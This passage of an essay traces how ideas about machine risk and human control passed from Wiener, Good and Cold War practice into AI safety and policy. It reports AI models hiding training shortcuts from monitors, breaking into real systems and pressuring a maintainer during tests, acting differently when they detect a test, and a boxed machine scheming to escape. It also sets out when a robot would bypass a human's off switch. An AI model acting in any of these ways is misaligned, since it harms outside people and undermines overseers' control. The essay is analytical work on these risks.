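That is a good argument for a law, but critics questioned Amodei's motives. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes rules to suit itself. Large laboratories can afford evaluators and paperwork more easily than new competitors. Other critics thought Anthropic was doing too little. In November, the Center for AI Safety organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warned about self-improving AI while racing to build it. The statement's organizers pointed out that in February Anthropic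 had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

Anthropic can answer that promising to stop on its own would mostly help its competitors. The locksmith in Berkeley's parable gave himself much the same reason for opening the safe. Unlike the locksmith, Anthropic is also asking for a law that would stop its competitors. How much this counts in its favor depends on whether it would accept strict rules that made it lose its lead.

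An American law would not bind Chinese laboratories, which is a reason to want the international effort the July letter called for. According to the newsletter Transformer, members of Congress had made three major proposals by December 4 that would each let the government block dangerous models. Congress had passed none of them, so Anthropic could still end its delay whenever it chose.

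## Which ideas about machine risk reached AI safety

Amodei's proposed waiting period addresses Wiener's time-scale problem, but this doesn't show that Amodei got the idea from Wiener, because anyone who thinks about fast machines might arrive at it. Showing that the idea was passed on rather than rediscovered requires evidence of a link between the two.

### What counts as a link

A citation is good evidence that an earlier idea influenced a later author if it dates from when that author was still working out the idea. A person who knew both the earlier and later authors is also good evidence, as is a method adopted in detail. A quotation added years later is much weaker, because people who already hold a view often look for distinguished predecessors.

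A shared story is even weaker evidence of influence. Later researchers retell the sorcerer's apprentice, as Wiener did, but they and Wiener may simply have seen the same Disney film. *AIs as Modern Genies*, on Schneier on Security, points out that warnings about badly worded wishes appear in every culture over thousands of years.

A missing citation also doesn't prove that an idea arose independently. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, discussed I. J. Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", roughly that people should treat their inferiors as they would want their superiors to treat them. Vinge clearly remembered hearing about the rule in the 1960s, but he could not find where Good had written it and asked his readers for help.

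### Good's argument from Vinge to Bostrom

Vinge quoted Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion, including its condition that the machine be docile, and gave a full reference. In the same paper, which he presented at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research center, he predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He called this event the Singularity because he thought existing models of the world would stop working at that point.

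Vinge thought Good had captured the runaway process but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. In his view, such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He also argued that nobody could safely lock it up and use its advice. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. If the masters spend one minute considering a suggestion, the prisoner has

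1,000,000 minutes / 525,600 minutes per year ≈ 1.9 years

to plan the next one, and could eventually offer "helpful advice" that also leads to escape. This is Wiener's time-scale problem with a scheming machine added, but Vinge's list of 30 sources does not include Wiener. He took the explosion from Good and probably worked out the problem of speed for himself.

Vinge also found an earlier use of the word "singularity." The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technology approaching an "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress rather than superhuman machines, so the remark is a precedent for Vinge's term but not his argument.

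In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute, named with Vinge's word. It became one of the first organizations devoted to AI safety. In 2013 he opened his paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with Good's paragraph, then took up Good's unexamined assumption about how much each improvement helps a machine make the next one.

Yudkowsky looked for evidence in human evolution. In *New report*, the announcement of his paper, he interpreted the continued growth of human ancestors' brains as a sign that extra brain size had become increasingly valuable, presumably because the brain's wiring had improved. Good had considered in 1962 whether large brains become impossible to organize. Yudkowsky had therefore adopted Good's argument and was trying to fill a gap in it, which is much stronger evidence of transmission than a quotation alone.

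The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a wider audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). He quoted Good's paragraph in the first chapter, including its condition that the machine be docile. In an endnote, he quoted Wiener's sentence about purpose as an exception to the early AI researchers' general lack of concern.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) complains that people usually leave out Good's condition. A Gizmodo article, for example, ended the quotation just before it. But Vinge, Bostrom and Russell all included the condition, so the complaint applies better to popular retellings than to the books and papers that shaped the field.

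Good's later worries had less influence. In a 1970 paper, he returned to the implications of superintelligent machines and proposed an association to study them. The paper was briefly famous because it revealed some details of his secret wartime work with Turing. Apparently nobody cited it for its discussion of superintelligence until Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon did in 2012, when Yudkowsky's institute was already 12 years old.

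Good once estimated that human-level AI would be worth at least one "megaKeynes", a million times the value of the economist John Maynard Keynes. According to Russell, Good later wondered whether he should have put a minus sign in front of the figure.

### How Wiener's sentence arrived

Wiener's warning about the purpose put into a machine reached AI safety less directly. Yudkowsky wrote about a similar problem in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) and in a 2007 essay on wishes that a machine grants too literally. A reader of his work later came across Wiener's 1960 article, was struck by the overlap, and matched passages from it to Yudkowsky's writings. This suggests that the people around Yudkowsky had not been reading Wiener all along, though it is weaker evidence of what Yudkowsky himself had read.

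Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ended the 1995 edition of his AI textbook by asking what would happen if the field succeeded. By 2013 he thought this might be the most important question facing humanity. *AI and Uncertainty* recounts how, while listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* in Paris, he realized that AI should serve the quality of human experience and that a machine would have to keep learning what people want.

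Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, gave the wrong-purpose problem a mathematical form. Suppose a machine controls n variables but its goal depends on only k of them. The machine will often push the others to extreme values, including some that people care about. For example, a factory has 100 workers to divide between production and maintenance, and each production worker makes 10 bottles an hour. If the goal is

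bottles per hour = 10 × production workers,

the best answer is 100 workers on production and none on maintenance. The machine has nothing against maintenance, but its goal gives maintenance no value. Russell compared the problem to the genie, King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice, and did not mention Wiener in the passage.

Russell and three colleagues then studied whether a machine would let people switch it off, in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). They quoted Alan Turing's 1951 suggestion of "turning off the power at strategic moments" but did not cite Wiener. They also discussed Stephen Omohundro's 2008 paper on the goals that almost any AI would adopt, and a 2015 paper on shutting machines down that Yudkowsky co-wrote.

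Wiener is much more prominent in Russell's 2019 book, where Russell calls the 1960 article "prescient but little-known". Russell may have read the article years earlier without citing it, but his published work suggests that he worked out the problem mainly from other sources and then recognized Wiener as a predecessor.

When Russell quoted Wiener's sentence, he replaced part of it with an ellipsis. In the omitted part, Wiener explains that people cannot interfere with the machine because its action is "so fast and irrevocable" that they lack the information to step in. Russell's own reason was that a machine told to fetch coffee will try to prevent anyone from switching it off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Wiener's operator has a working switch but learns of the danger too late, whereas Russell's may know exactly what is wrong and find that the machine has disabled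 the switch.

Long Now's *The purpose that we put into the machine* quotes Russell as saying that a machine's purpose has to be the one people desire, "otherwise we're toast."

### A machine that does not know what people want

Russell's main addition was a remedy, which was to build machines that are uncertain about human preferences and treat what people do as evidence of them.

In the off-switch game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. Russell's book gives the example of Robbie, a robot that could book an expensive hotel for a woman named Harriet. Robbie thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. His choices are worth

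- acting at once: (−40 + 60) / 2 = 10
- switching himself off: 0
- waiting: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18.

Waiting is best because Harriet stops the booking in the 40 percent of cases where she would hate it. In the other 60 percent its average value is 30. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If U is the action's value to a person who always chooses correctly, then

average of max(U, 0) ≥ max(average of U, 0),

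so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if U might be either positive or negative.

People make mistakes, however. Suppose Harriet makes the wrong choice with probability e, however much is at stake. Waiting is then worth

(1 − e) × 0.6 × 30 + e × 0.4 × (−20) = 18 − 26e.

Waiting for Harriet's decision is worth more than 10 only if e, the chance that she makes a mistake, is below about 31 percent. If she is less reliable than that, Robbie does better by booking the hotel without asking. If he is already certain that the booking is worth 10, waiting is worth only 10(1 − e), so he should bypass her if there is any chance of a mistake.

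Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought a robot was sometimes right to deny a person its off switch, as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool. But a very capable machine might judge adults equally unfit to use the switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended their off-switch result to any robot belief and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

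A machine with no idea what people want is useless, so designers can't solve this by making it as uncertain as possible. They also have to make sure its initial assumptions don't rule out what people really want. Russell's example is a robot that is sure a paperclip is worth between 25 and 75 cents to Harriet, when she values it at 12. As evidence comes in, the robot becomes more confident that the answer is 25 cents and stops deferring to her. The designer no longer has to state the right purpose but must still include it among the possibilities the robot considers. Russell suggested letting the robot infer preferences that nobody had listed, but in 2019 he knew of no working example.

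The game also assumes that the person understands what the robot proposes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers people who, like Wiener's uninformed operator, know less than the machine does. In that case, even a machine that is trying to help a perfectly rational person will sometimes avoid being switched off.

These theorems about simple imaginary machines show that a machine can be both obedient and useful under stated conditions. Wiener had seemed to deny this in his remarks about slavery. The theorems leave open whether anyone has built a machine that meets those conditions.

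### What got lost

Wiener's main example was a military machine that wins a war game on points while losing the country. The owners in Russell's examples have more benevolent aims. In one, people ask an AI to cure cancer quickly, and it gives everybody tumors to test treatments. In another, an AI removes acid from the oceans with a reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air.

Russell kept Wiener's point that nobody can practice for the real event. He wrote that for superintelligent systems with global effects there are "no simulators and no do-overs". But he left out the war, and with it the enemy and much of the pressure to act quickly. His example does allow for the downside of asking. If the interruption is worse for Harriet than a loss of 8, waiting is worth less than 10 and Robbie should book the hotel immediately. For a commander with fifteen minutes of warning, waiting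 might mean losing the whole retaliatory force. The same mathematics that justifies Robbie deferring to Harriet could therefore justify a military machine acting alone.

Wiener's concern with labor and ownership, which had led him to write to the automobile workers' union, became a separate subject. Russell's book also covers unemployment and autonomous weapons, but in a chapter on misuse, separate from the one on machines that become too intelligent.

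The off-switch game has one person and one robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the person could, at the extreme, represent the whole human race. This simplification is useful for proving a theorem, but it leaves out the conflict Wiener wrote to the union about, in which a robot that does exactly what a factory owner wants may still put the workers out of a job.

Good's proposal that the United Nations control a single machine disappeared because he made it in a little-known 1962 essay, while later writers learned from his famous 1965 paragraph. Bostrom's "singleton", a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order, resembles Good's idea, but the resemblance alone does not show that Bostrom drew on Good's proposal.

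### Choosing ancestors

"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (2024), a sociological study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, helps explain why the field could work on these problems for years without paying much attention to Wiener. It describes several overlapping communities that merged around effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and the study of threats to human survival. Their members learned from each other through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. People in such a network could develop an idea together without reading Wiener's 1960 article in *Science*.

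Support from eminent scientists became valuable once the field wanted wider acceptance. *Book Review* (2020), published on Slate Star Codex, a blog popular in these communities, praised Russell's book partly for showing that top scientists now took AI safety seriously. Bostrom and Russell could also quote Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, to show that the worry was neither new nor confined to amateurs.

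Two critics, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, argued in "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024) that the pursuit of human-level AI, including parts of the safety movement, grew out of ideas with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. This history may help explain which futures people in the field find attractive, but neither it nor a quotation from Wiener can show whether a machine with the wrong goal is dangerous.

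### Pinker's contrary reading

The literary agent John Brockman gathered essays about Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* in *Possible Minds* (2019). Several contributors treated Wiener's book as an early warning about AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, thought they had overlooked the more valuable part of it.

Pinker pointed out that Wiener also applied feedback to society. Laws, customs and a free press carry information about what is going wrong, and an open society can use it to control technology. He cited deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents, which have fallen by more than 95 percent from their highs in the first half of the twentieth century. Engineers and governments counted the deaths and changed their designs and rules.

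Pinker called stories about an AI with the wrong goal "self-refuting" because they assume people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it. They also assume a machine that can rewire brains but cannot work out what a person meant. He considered interpreting intentions and balancing conflicting goals part of intelligence, rather than features an engineer might forget to install.

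Pinker's account of feedback matches Wiener's views in the early 1950s, when Wiener feared people's use of machines more than the machines themselves. But Pinker does not discuss the 1960 article, in which Wiener considered machines that act before feedback can help. Engineers can use accident statistics to make cars safer because most people survive each accident and the car can be redesigned. This method would not work for a machine whose first serious mistake started a nuclear war.

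Pinker's point about understanding is better, because current language models usually do work out what a user means. An AI that floods a town because it misread an instruction about a dam now seems less likely. But a machine can understand what people want and pursue something else, as a salesman may know that a customer can't afford a car and sell it to him anyway. Pinker writes elsewhere in the essay that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". If so, intelligence cannot guarantee that a machine has the right goal.

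### Proofs and hidden shortcuts

AI systems of 2026 test the Wiener–Samuel dispute much harder than a checkers program did. Samuel held that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. On October 6, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply whole numbers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps, where n measures the length of the numbers. The mathematician David Harvey noted that month that experts had widely believed n log n to be the best possible. The AI therefore produced a better method even though the mathematics people had put into it included a mistaken expectation.

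The algorithm still followed from the training data, the instructions and the rules of the computer, as someone defending Samuel could point out. But the same is true of anything a computer could produce, so this doesn't answer Wiener's concern, because it gives no reason to think that the makers can predict the result.

In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with a colleague. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says his earlier prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced the model. Part of their dispute is about what went into the model. Samuel could have listed everything he put into his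 checkers program, but outsiders have no such list for a modern model.

These results support Wiener's view on originality. They are less useful for understanding the wrong-purpose problem, because a proof, like a game of checkers, has an exact standard of success. A computer can check each step of a proof, even a proof that no person would have thought of.

Google described a case with a less exact standard in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). Its engineers meant to penalize a model for taking shortcuts during training, but they accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

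Samuel could fairly say that people specified the penalty and that the model needed no will of its own to respond to it. But this is also a small example of Wiener's wrong-purpose problem, because the engineers wanted less cheating and the training partly rewarded the model for not mentioning it.

Pinker could also claim some support, since Google found the mistake, published it and used it to explain why the company does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The feedback worked because Google could detect shortcuts that the model had not mentioned. Anyone reading only the model's reasoning would have concluded that the penalty had succeeded.

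## What became of the methods for keeping people in control

Wiener's and Good's ideas reached AI safety mostly through books and papers. Cold War institutions also had practical methods for keeping people in control. They made rules about who could order an attack, posted operators to watch machines, set numerical limits on risk and tried to separate exercises from real operations. Military officials and AI companies now use versions of these methods, some much weaker than the originals.

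### Ordering a nuclear attack

Under positive control, bomber crews attacked only after receiving an explicit order. The rule about who gives that order has barely changed. Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* traces the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons to a 1948 National Security Council policy, which the Defense Department reaffirmed in 2024.

A president with sole authority can still have little to decide. According to Knight-Boyle, the memo on the atomic bomb that President Truman read in April 1945 assumed that the country would use the bomb on Japan. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, drafted the attack order in July, and the secretary of war approved it. The order listed four cities and called for dropping more bombs as soon as they were ready. Truman later insisted that the final decision had been his. He could have stopped the bombings, but other officials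 had settled nearly everything else. A president who got both the warning and the recommended response from an AI system could be in much the same position.

Since 2022, American officials have made several commitments about AI and nuclear weapons, two of them with China.

| Date | Commitment | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Biden administration promised to keep a person "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's nuclear decision. | Published policy of a past administration |
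| October 2024 | The same administration barred agencies from using AI to remove that person. | Trump canceled the guidance in June 2026. |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. | Both governments published it, with no means of checking compliance. |
| December 2024 | Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. | Law, but only a statement of policy |
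| June 2026 | A Senate committee approved a ban on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. | Committee draft |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. | Reported by one official |

Voice of America found that no written statement after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". If Bessent is right, the 2026 agreement covers far more than the 2024 statement.

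The phrase "positive human actions" resembles language nuclear officers have used since the 1950s, so in this case the idea of positive control probably passed directly from nuclear practice into AI policy. Trump canceled the 2024 guidance in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The published text does not mention nuclear weapons, but Trump also ordered a classified annex, which might mention them.

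The Senate draft would put a ban into law. It would still let AI help choose targets for nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand has proposed a separate bill to forbid that too.

### Human judgment over other weapons

The Pentagon has a looser rule for other weapons, Directive 3000.09, which it issued in November 2012 and last revised in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 2012 text, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The revision, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets guidelines for reducing the probability and consequences of failures. Unlike the nuclear standards, it gives no number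 for an acceptable probability.

The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires designers to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association pointed out that the 2023 revision again left "appropriate" undefined. An officer can therefore exercise judgment by deciding when and where to release a weapon, then leave it to find its own targets. The directive allows the last human decision to come much earlier than it did under positive control, which put it as late as possible, after the bombers had taken off.

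In June 2026 Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update its directive on autonomous weapons, and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed review schedule. Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the haste in a letter, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He wrote that the 2023 version requires weapons to work as intended, stay within a geographic area, allow termination and resist enemy manipulation. He feared that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians or allied troops to make the host country close its bases to American forces. Annual reviews suit a fast-changing technology, but they also give officials a yearly chance to weaken the rule without asking Congress.

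Under the Senate draft, judgment would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The military would have to keep records of how the weapon selected targets and collect data on failures and near misses. Historians had to piece together the failures and near misses of the Cold War from memoirs and declassified files. But the office that would test these weapons against adaptive enemies faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds.

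Written rules are also weak evidence of what people do. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report in which a congressional watchdog said that Pentagon AI projects, including some weapons, do not always follow the department's guidelines closely. Officials can also waive parts of the directive. Legislative text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's collection would require the defense secretary to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, but the military might already have used the weapon by then.

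Software that only recommends targets is harder to fit into the directive, because a person still approves each attack. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Claude through Palantir's Maven system during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) reports that a targeting doctrine the Pentagon approved in April gives AI a larger role in designating targets. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole chain of software behind an attack as a weapon system.

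Requiring a person to approve every attack may not, by itself, give people much control. Suppose ten officers each work eight hours a day, for a total of 4,800 minutes. If software recommends 600 targets a day, they can spend 8 minutes on each. If it recommends 6,000, they have 48 seconds. A person approves every attack in both cases, but in 48 seconds an officer can do little more than confirm that the software has made a recommendation.

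The pressure to do more with fewer people will probably grow. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September Defense Secretary Hegseth announced a new command to speed up the use of drones and robots. Its leaders want it operating by October 2027. Under their planning memo, which Vincent obtained and described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), the command is to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers.

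American nuclear weapons still have coded locks, called permissive action links, but Trump's memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly modify an AI system that troops depend on. This serves the "always" half of the always/never requirement. It may weaken the "never" half, because the company that built a model may be the first to notice a malfunction and would have no way to shut the model down.

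The memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. That definition leaves out how much time people have to act, which was the point of Wiener's time-scale problem.

### People who watch machines

Fitts and his colleagues had warned in 1951 that people make poor monitors of machines. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the argument famous in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that engineers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. When the computer fails, the operator has to take over, probably in unusual conditions and after months with little practice. If engineers chose a computer because it makes better or faster decisions, the operator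 cannot properly check those decisions as they happen. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training.

These methods clearly influenced later research on automation. Bainbridge cited Mackworth's vigilance research and discussed the Fitts list, which she thought was no longer enough for dividing work between people and machines. De Winter and Dodou argue that the Fitts report had already identified the problems later known as the ironies of automation.

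Psychologists later measured automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice over other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator and gave some of the students a computer that usually announced important events. Students with the computer noticed the events it missed 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it.

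Suppose the computer announces a share a of all events and people never miss an announced one. Together they catch

a + (1 − a) × 0.59,

which exceeds 0.97 only if a is above about 93 percent. A computer that catches 90 percent of events by itself would therefore leave the pair slightly worse off than a person alone. Students are not professional pilots, but pilots made similar mistakes in other simulator studies.

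In 2003, the Patriot air-defense missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later criticized how automatic the system was and how much its operators had learned to trust it. The operators could intervene, but they had little time and few independent ways to check the computer's output.

Monitors also depend on equipment that can fail. Weaver describes a crew that went to a Minuteman silo in 2008 to investigate a faulty sensor reading. They found that a fire had destroyed its wiring five days earlier without anyone knowing.

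Two medical studies from 2025 tested Bainbridge's concerns with modern AI. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult a chatbot's advice. For half of the doctors, the experimenters put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the others. They could have rejected the bad advice, since they had the case descriptions in front of them.

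Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies at four Polish centers that had begun using AI to spot precancerous growths. Doctors found growths in 28.4 percent of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it afterward. The drop fits Bainbridge's warning about fading skills, but the study was not randomized, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of it.

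AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, give ordinary users the job of monitoring a machine. In February 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let the agent act without asking permission in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They may have learned to step in only when something looks wrong, which is sensible if they notice the problems that matter. The study could not show how many bad actions users failed to interrupt.

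Anthropic reported in March that users approved 93 percent of its agent's permission requests. That rate is fine if nearly all the requests were harmless, but people who approve requests all day also stop reading them. The company responded by having another model check the agent's actions. This checker missed 17 percent of a set of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped.

Fitts and his colleagues had proposed that machines should monitor people. Anthropic's checker is a machine that monitors another machine, which leaves people further removed than before. Boredom does not affect its performance, but if the two models share a blind spot, the checker will miss the agent's errors there. The backup telephone lines of 1961 had a similar weakness because they all ran through one place.

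### Limits on risk

Since 1968, nuclear weapon designers have worked to limits on the chance of an unintended nuclear detonation: one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime and one in a million per accident. AI companies mostly test for dangerous abilities instead of calculating the odds of a disaster. Their safety frameworks describe each ability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and list the precautions a model needs once it has that ability.

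These documents often state precisely how much harm they consider severe or catastrophic. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's 2025 law on frontier AI counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Neither sets a maximum probability for such harm, whereas the Army analysts of 1955 had used both a measure of severity and a maximum probability.

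Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) examined whether AI companies should adopt numerical limits too. They thought limits on risk were better in principle, because they directly address what people care about. But they considered current risk estimates too unreliable a basis for deciding whether to release a model, so they recommended using risk limits to help set limits on models' abilities.

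The difficulty shows up as soon as somebody writes out the calculation. The chance that a model contributes to an attack in a given year is roughly

chance that someone tries × chance that the model gives decisive help × chance that the rest of the plan works.

A company can test how much the model helps, but it has to guess the other two quantities. If each guess could be ten times too high or too low, the answer could be off by a factor of 100 in either direction. Iklé's contemporaries had the same trouble with sabotage and gave no figure for it.

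The physicist Max Tegmark wants companies to calculate the chance of losing control of a very advanced AI. He takes his model from Arthur Compton, who helped lead the atomic bomb project. Compton told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance that the bomb would destroy the earth had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who did much of the physics, disliked the story because the calculations had shown that such a disaster was impossible, not merely unlikely.

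Engels, Tegmark and colleagues (2025) tried to measure part of the risk for AI by having weaker models supervise stronger ones in four games. With a skill gap at which the stronger player would win about 91 percent of chess games, the weaker model supervised successfully about 52 percent of the time in a debate game, but only 9 to 14 percent of the time in the other three. The study provides measurements, which the 1957 report lacked for human error. But using them to estimate the risk of losing control of a future system requires several further assumptions, and Tegmark's estimate of about 90 percent for very advanced AI depends on those assumptions.

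Weapon limits are also hard to apply to a product that people use constantly. If an AI service handles a billion requests a day and one in a million goes dangerously wrong, it has 1,000 dangerous failures a day. Heavy use lets a company count common failures instead of guessing at them, but rare disasters remain as hard to measure as accidental nuclear explosions.

Sandia's engineers avoided part of this problem by designing weapons to fail safely, with a barrier to keep stray electricity out. AI developers can build a similar barrier by cutting a model off from outside networks during a dangerous test, but in 2026 several failed to do so.

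### Tests that reached real systems

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents", published in September, Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

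NORAD had a false alarm in November 1979 when simulated data reached its live screens and made an exercise look real. The opposite mistake occurred in Anthropic's tests, where real systems were taken for part of an exercise.

| | NORAD, 1979 | Anthropic's tests, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What got mixed up | Simulated missiles appeared on live displays. | Models in a supposed simulation could reach real systems. |
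| Evidence of the mistake | Satellites showed no attack. | The models met signs that the systems were real. |
| Response to that evidence | Officers judged the alarm false. | The models discounted the signs and continued. |
| Ability to do harm | The display could not launch anything. | The models could act on outside systems directly. |
| Result | Fighters and a command plane took off. | Models broke into outside systems. |

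In both cases, the people in charge relied on a boundary between test and reality that failed. Physical separation, such as the test computer that NORAD lacked in 1979, works whether or not the officer or the model can tell a test from reality.

The comparison between the 1979 NORAD alarm and Anthropic's tests is limited. Anthropic examined four cases because something had gone wrong in them, so they don't show how often models stop when given similar evidence. NORAD's officers also had a procedure for checking with other sensors, while the models had instructions to attack. Nothing suggests that the alarm influenced the design of the tests.

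The false briefing may not be the main cause. In a separate test in July, for which the UK AI Security Institute had left internet access on, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. It reported in October that this did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Better labels on tests would not fix that behavior, whereas a NORAD officer who learned that an alarm was false had no reason to keep preparing for war.

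### The case against nuclear comparisons

Many AI researchers distrust comparisons with nuclear weapons. A bomb does not learn, and a component its designers test today will behave in much the same way next year. Companies sell AI to the public and update it every few months. A country needs rare material and large factories to make a bomb, but anyone with a suitable computer can copy a finished AI model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that a policy of keeping AI in a few hands, as governments do with nuclear weapons, would be hard to enforce and would create single points of failure. They would rather make society more resilient to misuse.

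This is a strong objection to borrowing both nuclear treaties and deterrence. "Superintelligence Strategy" (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) borrows deterrence when it proposes that rival countries restrain each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a government may have trouble telling a dangerous training run from an ordinary one, which invites the kind of mutual alarm that Schelling described.

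The objection also counts against numerical limits, because a changing product and inventive attackers are real obstacles to them. It is much weaker against methods concerning people and organizations. Bainbridge found the vigilance problem in ordinary industrial control rooms, and the trial in Pakistan found overreliance among doctors. Neither problem depended on anything specific to nuclear weapons. A backup that shares a fault with the main system is also a poor backup in a software company, as well as in a warning network.

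Systems that learn may behave better when they detect a test, a problem Sandia never had when it burned circuit boards. When the UK institute ran its scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear outside the laboratory. RAND's air-defense crews are a closer comparison than any weapon, because the crews knew that the bombers on their screens were imaginary.
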